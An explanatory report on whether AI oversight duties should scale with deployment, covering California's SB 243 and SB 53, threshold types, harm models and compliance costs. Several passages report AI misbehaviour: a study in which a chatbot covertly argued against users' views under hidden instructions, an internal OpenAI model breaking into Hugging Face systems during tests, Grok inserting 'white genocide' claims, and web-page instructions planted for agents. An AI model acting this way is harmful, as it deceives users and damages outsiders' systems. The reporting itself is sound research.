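# Should AI oversight duties grow with deployment, or apply equally at any scale?

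## What it means for a safety duty to depend on scale

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly require companies to test their systems, report serious failures and let outsiders inspect their work. Some of these laws apply to every company that offers a certain kind of product, while others apply only to companies above a certain size or place heavier duties on them. If two chatbots both hold long, personal conversations with the public, but one has 100 million users and the other has 5,000, should their companies face the same requirements for testing, incident reporting and audits?

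American legislators face this question repeatedly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot-specific state bills in 2026. California has already passed laws of both kinds. The California Legislature's *California SB 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. It applies to anyone who makes one available to a user in the state. Its definition sets no minimum number of users, so both chatbots would fall under it. SB 53, from the same year, covers the most powerful AI models and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

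### The basic terms

An *oversight duty* is a legal obligation meant to keep an AI system safe or reveal its risks, such as testing, reporting incidents or submitting to an audit. A *uniform rule* puts such a duty on every provider of a given kind of system, whatever its size. A *scaled rule* increases the duties with size, either gradually or in steps.

"Provider" covers two roles, developer and deployer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, takes its definitions of these roles from American and Australian government standards. A *developer* creates AI models or systems, and a *deployer* uses them in a product or service, either for the public or for its own staff. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own model inside the company. Many large AI companies are both developers and deployers, but a five-person startup that rents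 a model from one of them and sells it as a maths tutor is only a deployer.

The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a covered chatbot available, whether or not they built it. But a chatbot with 5,000 users may well run on a model that serves hundreds of millions of people through other products, so a rule that scales with use has to specify whether to count the chatbot's users or the model's.

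*Deployment volume* is how much a system is used, measured in users, queries, running copies or computing power used. A system can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. A company that runs ten thousand copies of an AI agent day and night is a single customer, but it uses the system far more than ten thousand people who each ask one question a week.

A *threshold* is a number above which extra duties apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, describes it as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Thresholds are routine outside AI. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue fall below one threshold in labour law and are exempt from its recordkeeping duties, while banks with $250 billion or more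 in assets get extra attention from the Federal Reserve. Providers between two thresholds form a *tier* and owe the same duties. A scheme with tiers may also have a *floor*, the minimum duties that bind everyone in it.

SB 53 places some duties on every *frontier developer* and more on large ones. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each must publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). A "large frontier developer" must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the California Department of Technology, a frontier developer legally counts as large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A developer whose models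 all stay under 10^26 operations falls outside the scheme.

### Four things that people call scale

Lawyers and legislators invoke scale constantly and seldom say what they mean by it, as McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, document at some length. They define it as the relationship between the amount of an activity and its costs and benefits. Debates about AI oversight use the word more loosely still, for at least four different quantities:

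- the amount of use, which is deployment volume;
- the size of the firm, in staff, revenue or spending;
- training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model;
- capability, or what the model can actually do.

The four can diverge, though they often go together because rich companies can afford to train large models and large models tend to attract users. Suppose a dozen people release a homework app that runs on a small, cheap model, and 30 million teenagers take it up within a year. Use is enormous, but everything else is small. Or suppose a supermarket chain with 200,000 employees tries out a shift-planning chatbot on 300 of its managers. The firm is huge, but its AI activity is trivial. A laboratory might train a model with more than 10^26 operations and keep it for its own research, in which case compute and capability are high but there are no public users. Finally,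 a small team could use a small fraction of the compute behind a much larger model to train a compact one on its outputs (a technique called distillation), and the compact model could be nearly as good at finding software flaws.

That last gap between compute and capability has already appeared in practice. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, could outperform many then-leading models at mathematics and coding despite being far smaller than o1. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both fields. Much of these models' ability came from the computing power they used while answering a question, which a count of training operations excludes. As a result, two models with identical capabilities may face different legal rules, as Maldonado observes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal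 Definition Should Too*.

A scheme can treat some of these quantities separately. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document from September 2025, grades risks by three factors. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists them as the level of intelligence, the nature of the application and the scale of the application. These factors separate capability from use and do not include the size of the firm.

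### When the cost of a duty arises

Duties also differ in what makes their cost go up, and this affects how much a scaled rule would change.

Testing is mostly a fixed cost for each model, so it costs more per user when the model has fewer users. If a set of safety tests costs $500,000 (an invented figure), that is half a cent per user for a chatbot with 100 million users and $100 per user for one with 5,000.

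The burden of incident reporting grows with the number of incidents. Bommasani and colleagues count this in its favour, since a company has to report only when something goes wrong. Under SB 53, a frontier developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*, the deadline is 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The duty takes some work even in a year without incidents, because a company has to monitor for them.

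Newsom signed California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It requires chatbot operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The total cost of age checks rises with each new user. Giving everyone the protections looks closer to a one-off design cost, which may make it the natural choice for a small operator, though it means treating adult customers as children.

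Audits and monitoring cost money for as long as the system runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that no model is permanently safe, because users keep finding ways around its safeguards and attackers plant instructions in web pages for AI agents to read. A widely used system therefore needs continuous monitoring, as other important software does. Some of the cost grows with deployment, because more conversations require more monitoring. Other costs recur on a fixed schedule regardless of scale, such as the annual report that SB 243 requires from July 2027.

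A uniform rule can cost larger providers more even without a threshold, because some compliance costs rise with each user or incident. The argument over scale is sharpest for testing, audits and periodic paperwork, which may cost a small provider almost as much as a large one.

### Four kinds of threshold

Anyone who writes a threshold into law must choose what it measures. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of threshold, which correspond closely to the four meanings of scale, and pair each with a precedent from another field.

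| Kind of threshold | What an AI law might count | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | US workplace safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs |
| Cost-level | Compute-related cost of building the model | The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
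| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |
| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra scrutiny on platforms with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU |

*Monthly active users* are the different people who use a service in a month, usually averaged over several months. ChatGPT's EU user numbers have made that last precedent directly relevant to AI. Bommasani and colleagues add that impact depends on the type of use as well as the number of users, for instance where a model helps to decide who gets a job, a home or medical care.

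The main advice on setting thresholds is to pick the quantity that fits the purpose. A legislature that wants to shelter startups can exempt firms by headcount or revenue. If it fears misuse of a dangerous capability, it should base the threshold on test results, and if it fears wide disruption, on impact. Experts in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) broadly agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes and use different metrics. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that thresholds for compute, capability and risk are not interchangeable.

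This advice is hard to follow in practice. A developer can estimate training compute before it starts training, but it learns the test results only after development and the number of users only after release. A threshold based on user numbers is therefore reached too late to trigger a duty about, for example, how to handle training data. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may also not know how many people run it.

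Bommasani and colleagues are especially wary of developer-level thresholds because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, and note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may count as fairly small by conventional measures such as headcount. Their other concern is that such thresholds would cover giant companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI, like the supermarket chain above. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on a draft, agreed that compute thresholds combined with other metrics were preferable for now.

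Ball and Ramakrishnan take nearly the opposite view and want the duty to depend on the firm, though on something more specific than its staff or turnover. Their illustrative statute covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. This threshold answers the supermarket objection well, but it is likely to miss a laboratory that, like DeepSeek, gets good results cheaply. California combined the two approaches in SB 53, which uses compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to identify the large ones among them.

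### Why scale duties, and why not

The simplest argument for scaling is that a fault in a widely used system exposes more people to harm. If a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000, a chatbot with 100 million users will hurt about a thousand people, while one with 5,000 users will most likely hurt nobody. McKenna and Hartzog remark that technologies which affected only a few people would be less worthy of categorical regulation. The harm may also grow faster than the number of users. In *Regulating at Scale*, Ohm (2018) argues that most laws either treat all actors alike or assume that a company twice as large is only twice as harmful, which seriously underestimates the harm from some digital companies.

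Large providers are also better able to comply. California legislators amended SB 53 to add a revenue threshold, then $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to remain short of officials who understand frontier AI even if money is plentiful, and would rather not see those officials spread across hundreds of minor firms.

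Supporters of uniform rules focus on the individual user. A teenager who confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot needs a safe response just as badly whether the chatbot has few users or many. Much of product safety law works this way. For example, the limit on lead in a toy does not depend on how many toys the maker sells.

Some dangers, moreover, can arise with only one user, or none. A model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous even if its only user is one competent customer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that hazardous properties may emerge while a model is still in training, and that a developer could create risks by using a powerful model internally, for example to trade on financial markets. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that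 further legislation may then be necessary. This objection applies most strongly to thresholds based on users or revenue; a threshold based on capability might still cover a dangerous model with few or no users.

Lastly, a uniform rule gives companies no threshold to stay under. Any threshold rewards a company for stopping just short of it, or for choosing measurements that make it look smaller, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this where a law counts training compute. American drug law has long had this problem with compounding, in which a pharmacist or doctor prepares a drug, traditionally for one patient, without the approval that a manufactured drug needs. A uniform rule must still define which products it covers, and a company of any size can contest that definition. SB 243 exempts certain video-game characters and voice-activated speakers, and McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write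 AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have been pressing states to word their chatbot rules so that some key products are excluded.

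## Which harms grow with use and which do not

Only some harms grow with use, although the case for scaling duties with deployment volume assumes that more use means more harm. If a model gives bad medical advice, the damage grows as more people ask it medical questions. The chance that somebody tries to build a weapon with a model also rises with the number of users, but it levels off. A thief who copies a model from its developer's servers can do the same damage with it whether it had 100 million users or none.

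### Harm in proportion to use

The simplest relation holds when every use carries the same small chance of going wrong:

expected harm = N × p × h

The expected harm from an AI system depends on the number of uses, the chance that a single use causes harm, and the size of that harm. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of 10 million uses. That happens about once every 1,000 days at 10,000 uses a day, and ten times a day at 100 million.

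As supporters of uniform rules stress, each user faces the same risk on both services. But someone who wants to prevent the most harm for a given effort will care a great deal about N, because a fix that halves p prevents five incidents a day on the large service and one every five and a half years on the small one.

But the same arithmetic applies to a whole market. If 10,000 small chatbots each have 10,000 uses a day, their combined 100 million uses cause ten incidents a day, though each provider has only one about every three years. Exempting all of them leaves as much harm as exempting one chatbot with 100 million daily uses. So the argument for exempting small providers depends partly on their combined share of total use, which a threshold applied to each company separately does not account for.

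### Small effects on many people

Political persuasion is a common example of a harm that might be tiny for each user but large in total. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion under fairly realistic conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

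Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. On that measure, the hidden campaign shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

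Five weeks into the hidden campaign, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. The number of persuasive conversations seems to have mattered little. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose earlier conversations offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

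It is tempting to multiply the result up. One per cent of 100 million users is a million votes, which would decide most elections. The experiment does not support that figure, for several reasons:

- The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Multiplied by 100 million, that is anything from 1.6 million people moving the wrong way to 3.7 million moving as intended.
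- The chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. The 1 point measures movement towards the side the chatbot took with each person and is not a swing to either side of the question.
- The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans hold firm views. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.
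- Users noticed something. The group with the hidden campaign rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it. On a service with 100 million users, somebody would probably publish the transcripts, and the effect per person might then shrink.

The persuasive effect could also be larger than measured here. The instructions were deliberately mild, and the experiment did not include a model trained specifically to persuade, which a company could build.

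A better estimate would split p in two. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate receiving a message from accepting it. In the field experiment, the hidden instructions raised the share of people who received a persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who received one because of the instructions, still far below the effect of the open conversation. Extrapolating to a national service would require both numbers for that service.

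Scale still matters here, perhaps more than for any other harm in this section. If a chatbot with 5,000 users shifted 1% of them, that would be 50 people, which might affect a parish council election. Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close national election.

### Serious harm on a mid-sized service

The best-known allegations of serious harm to individual users concern Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters or create their own. It had more than 20 million monthly active users, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Even if all of them lived in the EU, that would be less than half of the EU's threshold of 45 million. The company also had only about 70 employees in 2025, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*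 (2026).

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that the app caused her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. Other families also sued. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described one case in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. Kentucky's complaint, filed in January 2026, alleges that the product encourages suicide, exposes minors to sexual content and lacks effective age checks.

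No court has decided whether any of this is true. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward and held that the app could count as a product for claims about its defects. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. Garcia's case ended in October 2026, the same month Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, an app maker's summary of the court dockets, Moen (2026) concludes that no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of October 25, 2026.

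If the families are right, severe harm occurred on a service much smaller than the largest. That fits the proportional relation, under which 20 million users are enough for severe harm to be expected. It may also mean that p, the chance of an incident per use, differs between services. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) suggests that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. A service with 1 million uses a day and a p of 1 in 100,000 causes ten incidents a day, the same number as a service with 100 times the use and a hundredth of the risk per use.

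The evidence for this drift is weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a federal duty of care, relies on the popularity of companion chatbots among teenagers, which doesn't measure the rate of harm. It also cites the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026, so a large provider's safeguards may not be good either. Still, a law written as if p were equal across services could put its lightest duties on the services where each conversation is most dangerous.

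### When one attempt may be enough

Some misuse could be so destructive that the main concern is whether anyone attempts it at all. Let q be the chance that a given user tries to use the system for a catastrophic attack. Then 1 − q is the chance that this user does not, and (1 − q)^N is the chance that none of N users does. So:

chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − q)^N

N is now the number of users, because the intention belongs to a person. The table uses an assumed value of one in a million for q, and the event is too rare to check this value well against experience. The last column also uses an assumed success rate of 1 in 100 attempts.

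| Users | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% | 10% |
| 100 million | 100 | nearly 100% | 63% |

The chance of an attempt at first rises almost in proportion to the number of users, then levels off near 100%. Between 10 million and 100 million users, it rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A threshold in that range would single out the largest providers even though their mid-sized competitors carry almost the same risk.

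The last column shows that the number of attempts matters again when most attempts fail. A success rate of 1 in 100 moves the curve to the right by a factor of 100, which makes the difference between 10 million and 100 million users large. If a model gives attackers more help, the curve flattens at a smaller number of users, and user numbers distinguish less between providers. A legislator therefore needs some idea of the model's capability before deciding whether a count of users is informative.

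The formula also treats users as random draws from the population, but attackers choose which service to use. Someone with a plan can try several services and settle on one that helps. So q might be highest on the service with the weakest safeguards, however few users it has, and if small providers were exempt, attackers would know which services to try.

### Harm without public users

Public use is irrelevant to a third group of harms. Let r be the chance in a given year that someone steals a model or that it causes serious damage inside the company, and H the size of the damage:

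expected harm per year = r × H

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm (both figures are invented), the expected harm is $10 million a year, whether the model has 100 million public users or none.

Theft is the clearest case of a harm that does not grow with use. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that AI risks emerge during development as well as adoption, and give as examples the theft of a model for use in weapons development and a system's escape from control. They contrast a tool that screens job applicants, which is dangerous because of how employers use it, with the general-purpose model underneath, which may acquire dangerous capabilities during training.

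The risk of weight theft is not fully independent of use. A famous model may attract more thieves, and a company that serves it from many data centres has more copies to guard. But these effects seem weak compared with the proportional growth of other harms, and even a laboratory that has never released anything can have its weights stolen.

The other source of such harm is internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why a model may be more dangerous inside the company than outside. Developers often remove safeguards for their own staff and use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. They may also let the model read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can do. An employee who misuses the model may be able to rewrite the system's instructions, whereas a customer has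 only a limited, logged connection to the public version.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during internal tests in July 2026. It identifies a research model reserved for internal use as the main driver. The incident shows that a model without public users can harm outsiders, but one case cannot establish how large r is.

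The law covers internal use unevenly. Kwon and Casper compared rules enacted or proposed in 2025 in the United States and the EU. California's SB 53 addresses internal use and requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of its risks, but it doesn't define some of the terms that trigger its duties. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would be enforced only once a company released the system to outsiders.

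### Is internal use also volume?

One could object that internal deployment does depend on scale. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model around the clock, and the number of copies running is one measure of deployment volume. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's announcement that Grok, his company's model, would read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day. That volume is comparable to a leading chatbot's, even though no users are entering prompts.

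The objection is right about accidents that can happen in any task. Suppose a company runs 10,000 internal copies, each copy completes 100 tasks a day, and 1 task in 10 million does serious damage. That is a million tasks a day, so the company should expect an incident every ten days. The proportional formula works as long as N counts tasks. If N counted users, it would be zero for this company, which is a good reason not to rely on users alone.

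More copies may also add risk that the formula leaves out. Kwon and Casper warn that several AI systems working together can behave in ways that none of them would alone. Ten copies can form 45 pairs and 1,000 copies nearly 500,000, so if interactions between copies cause problems, the risk could grow faster than the number of copies.

But the objection does not apply to theft, since a thief can take weights that nobody is running. It is also weak when the danger comes from what the system has permission to do. One copy that can alter the company's security settings may be a greater hazard than 10,000 copies that summarise meetings, but a threshold on copies or computing power would treat the 10,000 as the greater hazard. A rule based on internal volume would also depend on the developer's own count, because outsiders can estimate the popularity of a public chatbot, but only the developer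 knows how many copies it runs for itself.

### Why identical copies fail together

Every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same faults. This makes copies more likely to fail together, but it does not change the expected number of failures.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use software to check prescriptions, and each loses it on one day in 100. If every hospital has a different product and the failures are unrelated, about ten hospitals are without it on a typical day and hardly ever more than twenty. If they all run one model that breaks down everywhere at once, all 1,000 lose it on the same day, once every 100 days. The average is ten hospitals a day in both cases, but neighbouring hospitals could lend pharmacists only in the first. So h, the harm from each failure, grows with the number of failures that coincide, and total harm grows faster than use. This is one way a company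 twice as large can be more than twice as harmful, as Ohm claims.

Researchers call widespread reliance on one model *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because the decision-makers who share it make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a single model's errors as perfectly correlated across institutions.

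Copies of a chatbot do not always fail together. They hold different conversations, so a fault triggered by an unusual combination of words will affect one user at a time, as in the 1-in-10-million example. Many copies can fail at once when they meet the same trigger, such as a faulty update, a change to the model's standing instructions or a trick posted online for evading safeguards. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, on subjects from baseball to sinus treatments.

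A small provider that rents its model is also exposed to correlated failure, because its users get the same bad answers at the same time as everyone else using that model. Using a different model may help less than expected. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites support for the view that the problem extends to different models trained on the same data, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the idea that models with shared components tend to produce correlated outputs. The scale of a correlated failure depends on the total number of people using the model, or even a family of models, and no single deployer can determine that from its own user count.

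Researchers disagree about how harmful monoculture is. In hiring, the usual worry is that an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software will face the same software everywhere. If ten employers each wrongly reject a fifth of good applicants, independently of one another, all ten will reject only about one good applicant in ten million. If they share a single model with the same error rate, all ten will reject one in five. But this comparison overstates the benefit of using separate products, because their errors are unlikely to be independent. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of this kind of exclusion, even though Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper. A shared model also has a safety advantage, because a single repair fixes every copy.

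### Incident counts without a number of uses

These questions would be easier to settle if we could estimate p from incident records, but we rarely can, because few records include the number of uses.

Suppose one provider reports 50 serious incidents in a year from 1 billion conversations, and another reports 5 from 1 million. The second provider's chatbot is 100 times more dangerous per conversation, with one incident per 200,000 conversations compared with one per 20 million for the first. A regulator who saw only the incident counts would probably investigate the wrong company. Counts can also mislead over time. If incidents double in a year when use triples, the system has become safer per use.

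The lawsuits show how little one can learn afterwards about how often harm occurred. Character.AI agreed to settle five cases and had about 20 million monthly users, but the resulting ratio of one in 4 million is almost meaningless as a rate of harm. The settlements did not establish harm, the five cases leave out families who never sued, and a monthly user count does not measure how many conversations users had or how many different people used the service over several years. Families have brought similar suits against OpenAI, which denies responsibility, but a parent could not tell which chatbot is safer by comparing the number of suits against each company.

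A clean record is especially uninformative for a small provider. A chatbot with 10,000 uses a day has 3.65 million in a year. If its true incident rate is 1 in 10 million uses, it has about a 70% chance of a year without an incident. By a statistical rule of thumb, zero events in N trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 3/N. Here that is about 1 in 1.2 million, roughly eight times the true rate. A service with 100 million uses a day reaches 3.65 million uses in under an hour.

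Records also include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. More journalists, researchers and lawyers watch popular services, so records may capture a larger share of incidents at those services than at obscure ones. Internal deployment is the extreme case because, as Kwon and Casper point out, it produces no user reports or press coverage. Outsiders therefore know neither the number of incidents nor the number of uses unless the company discloses them.

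## What duties cost small and large providers

Regulators need to know what prevention costs, even if they know exactly how often each chatbot causes harm. Some compliance costs hardly vary with the number of users, so a duty may cost more than it saves on a small service even if it is well worth the cost on a large one.

### Fixed and variable costs

A *fixed cost* stays the same whatever the number of users, while a *variable cost* rises with each one. If a duty costs F dollars a year plus v dollars for each of N users, then:

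average cost per user = F/N + v

The first part shrinks as N grows, as in the earlier example of safety tests.

*Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004) traces the fixed costs of compliance to equipment, paperwork and legal advice. A jewellery company with 90 employees told Congress that it spent $4,000 revising its application form and job descriptions after a disability law passed. It would have spent about the same if it had planned to hire nobody. Learning what the law requires is also a fixed cost. A chatbot company with customers in twenty states has to do this for all twenty, however few customers it has in each.

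Some costs rise in jumps. If a rule effectively requires someone to be on call for incidents at all hours, a company needs about five people, and those five could probably handle a hundred times as many users. Large firms can also do the work that grows with the number of users more cheaply, because they can employ a specialist, while a small firm's owner fills in the forms at the weekend.

Most of the studies that Bradford reviews find that regulation puts small businesses at a disadvantage. One estimated that American firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. The main exception is a 1986 study of pollution control by the economists William Brock and David Evans, who found no widespread disadvantage for small businesses. They suggested that formal exemptions and lax enforcement might explain this. If so, the result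 is weak evidence of what full compliance would have cost.

A small firm can sometimes avoid the problem by buying a ready-made product. Bradford mentions standardised pension plans, which a specialist designs once and sells to many small employers. An AI developer could similarly test a model once and share the results with every company that rents it. Those results would not fully cover a company that gives the model new instructions or trains it further, because that company has made a somewhat different product.

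### Estimates for AI rules

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, it published cost estimates for "high-risk" systems, meaning those with sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. It expected a supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 meeting the requirements for an average system costing about €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification.

A quality management system, a set of written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, costs much more. The Commission's supporting study, by a research consortium that included the think tank CEPS, estimated that creating one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for upkeep. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, warned in 2021 that a firm with €10 million in turnover could therefore pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. CEPS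 researchers objected that many companies already have a quality management system and would only need to adapt it.

The disagreement is mostly about who has to pay the fixed cost of compliance. If compliance cost €400,000, it would take 4% of annual turnover at a firm with €10 million in turnover, but 0.004% at a company with €10 billion. A firm that already had the required procedures would pay far less.

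All these figures are forecasts about a draft that legislators later changed. Bradford's warnings about older estimates seem to apply here: an agency that proposes a rule has a reason to underestimate its cost, and the firms that must obey the rule have a reason to exaggerate it.

### The break-even test

Suppose a duty avoids b dollars of harm per user each year. It is worth imposing on a provider when the harm avoided exceeds the cost:

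b × N > F + v × N

Rearranging gives the number of users above which the duty pays for itself:

N > F / (b − v)

This is Bradford's formula for a small-business exemption, with size measured in users. If v is larger than b, the duty costs more than it saves for every user, so it is not worth imposing on any provider.

This example uses a duty that costs a flat $1 million a year and two invented harms. The mild harm is bad advice that costs 1 user in 20 about $20, or $1 per user on average. The severe harm is an injury valued at $10 million that happens to 1 user in 100,000 each year, or $100 per user on average. If the duty halves the harm, it avoids $0.50 per user in the mild case and $50 in the severe case. The table adds a moderate harm and a cheaper duty.

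| Harm avoided per user each year | Break-even for a $1 million duty | Break-even for a $100,000 duty |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 2 million users | 200,000 users |
| $5 | 200,000 users | 20,000 users |
| $50 | 20,000 users | 2,000 users |

The break-even point for the $1 million duty is a hundred times higher for the mild harm than for the severe one, so no single threshold can suit both. With a threshold of 2 million users, a provider with 1.9 million would be exempt from a duty that would cost it $1 million and prevent $95 million of severe harm. With a threshold of 20,000, a provider with 20,000 users would have to spend $1 million to prevent $10,000 of mild harm. A threshold of 200,000 would be about ten times too high for the severe harm and ten times too low for the mild one.

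A law could instead set a separate threshold for each duty. The cost of complying matters as much as the severity of the harm, so an inexpensive duty that guards against a moderate harm can justify the same threshold as an expensive duty that guards against a severe one.

Variable costs raise the break-even point more for mild harms than for severe ones. If the duty also costs $0.10 per user, it rises from 2 million users to 2.5 million for the mild harm, but only from 20,000 to about 20,040 for the severe one.

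The test can justify a duty that looks pointless to the company paying for it. With 20,000 users, the severe harm would occur about once in five years, so most providers of that size would see no injury in a given year and might feel that the money was wasted.

### Should the smallest firms always be exempt?

In Bradford's formula, as a firm's size approaches zero, so does the benefit of regulating it, but the fixed cost stays the same. Below some size, the cost therefore always exceeds the benefit, and an exemption looks efficient.

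The legal scholar Richard Pierce argued against exemptions for small businesses in *Small Is Not Beautiful* (1998). According to Bradford, Pierce argued that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harms that regulation is meant to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Pierce also held that a rule is good if its benefits exceed its costs.

Bradford replies that even if Pierce's premise is right, it only lowers the number of users at which the duty breaks even. If small chatbots were ten times as dangerous per user, the $1 million duty would avoid $5 of mild harm per user and break even at 200,000 users, but a provider with 5,000 users would still fall below that. A rule with a net benefit overall might do even more good if it exempted the firms for which it produces a net loss.

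This answers Pierce's second point well. But a tenfold difference in danger moves the exemption threshold a lot, and a legislator who ignored it would mistakenly exempt every provider with between 200,000 and 2 million users. Pierce's factual claim matters a great deal for AI, because we have little idea how the rate of harm varies with provider size.

Bradford also counts the cost of running exemptions, which weakens the case for them. Regulators have to police the exemption as well as the rule, companies have to find out whether they qualify, and some will rearrange their business so that they do. Suppose 50 providers have 1 million users each and the mild harm is at stake. Exempting them saves $50 million in compliance and allows $25 million of harm, a net gain of $25 million. If administering and enforcing the exemption costs more than $25 million, regulating everyone is better.

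More fundamentally, the implication fails for some AI risks because it assumes that a tiny firm can do almost no harm. That assumption is reasonable for wages or factory smoke, but not for the theft of a model. The model in the earlier example carried $10 million a year in expected harm from theft or an internal accident. A $1 million security duty that cut this by a fifth would avoid $2 million of harm even if the developer had no users.

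Bradford allows for this, arguing that size should be measured by whatever increases a rule's benefits, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or pollutants discharged for an environmental rule. For theft, that would be something like the model's capability. An exemption for weak models might therefore pass the test, but one for models with few users would not.

Brock and Evans had already defended tiers more formally in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985). In their model, the regulator taxes harmful activity, and both the firm and the agency bear administrative costs when the tax is collected. Firms differ in size because some have better managers. When larger firms can comply more cheaply per unit, lighter rules for smaller firms may be "Pareto-superior", meaning they make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

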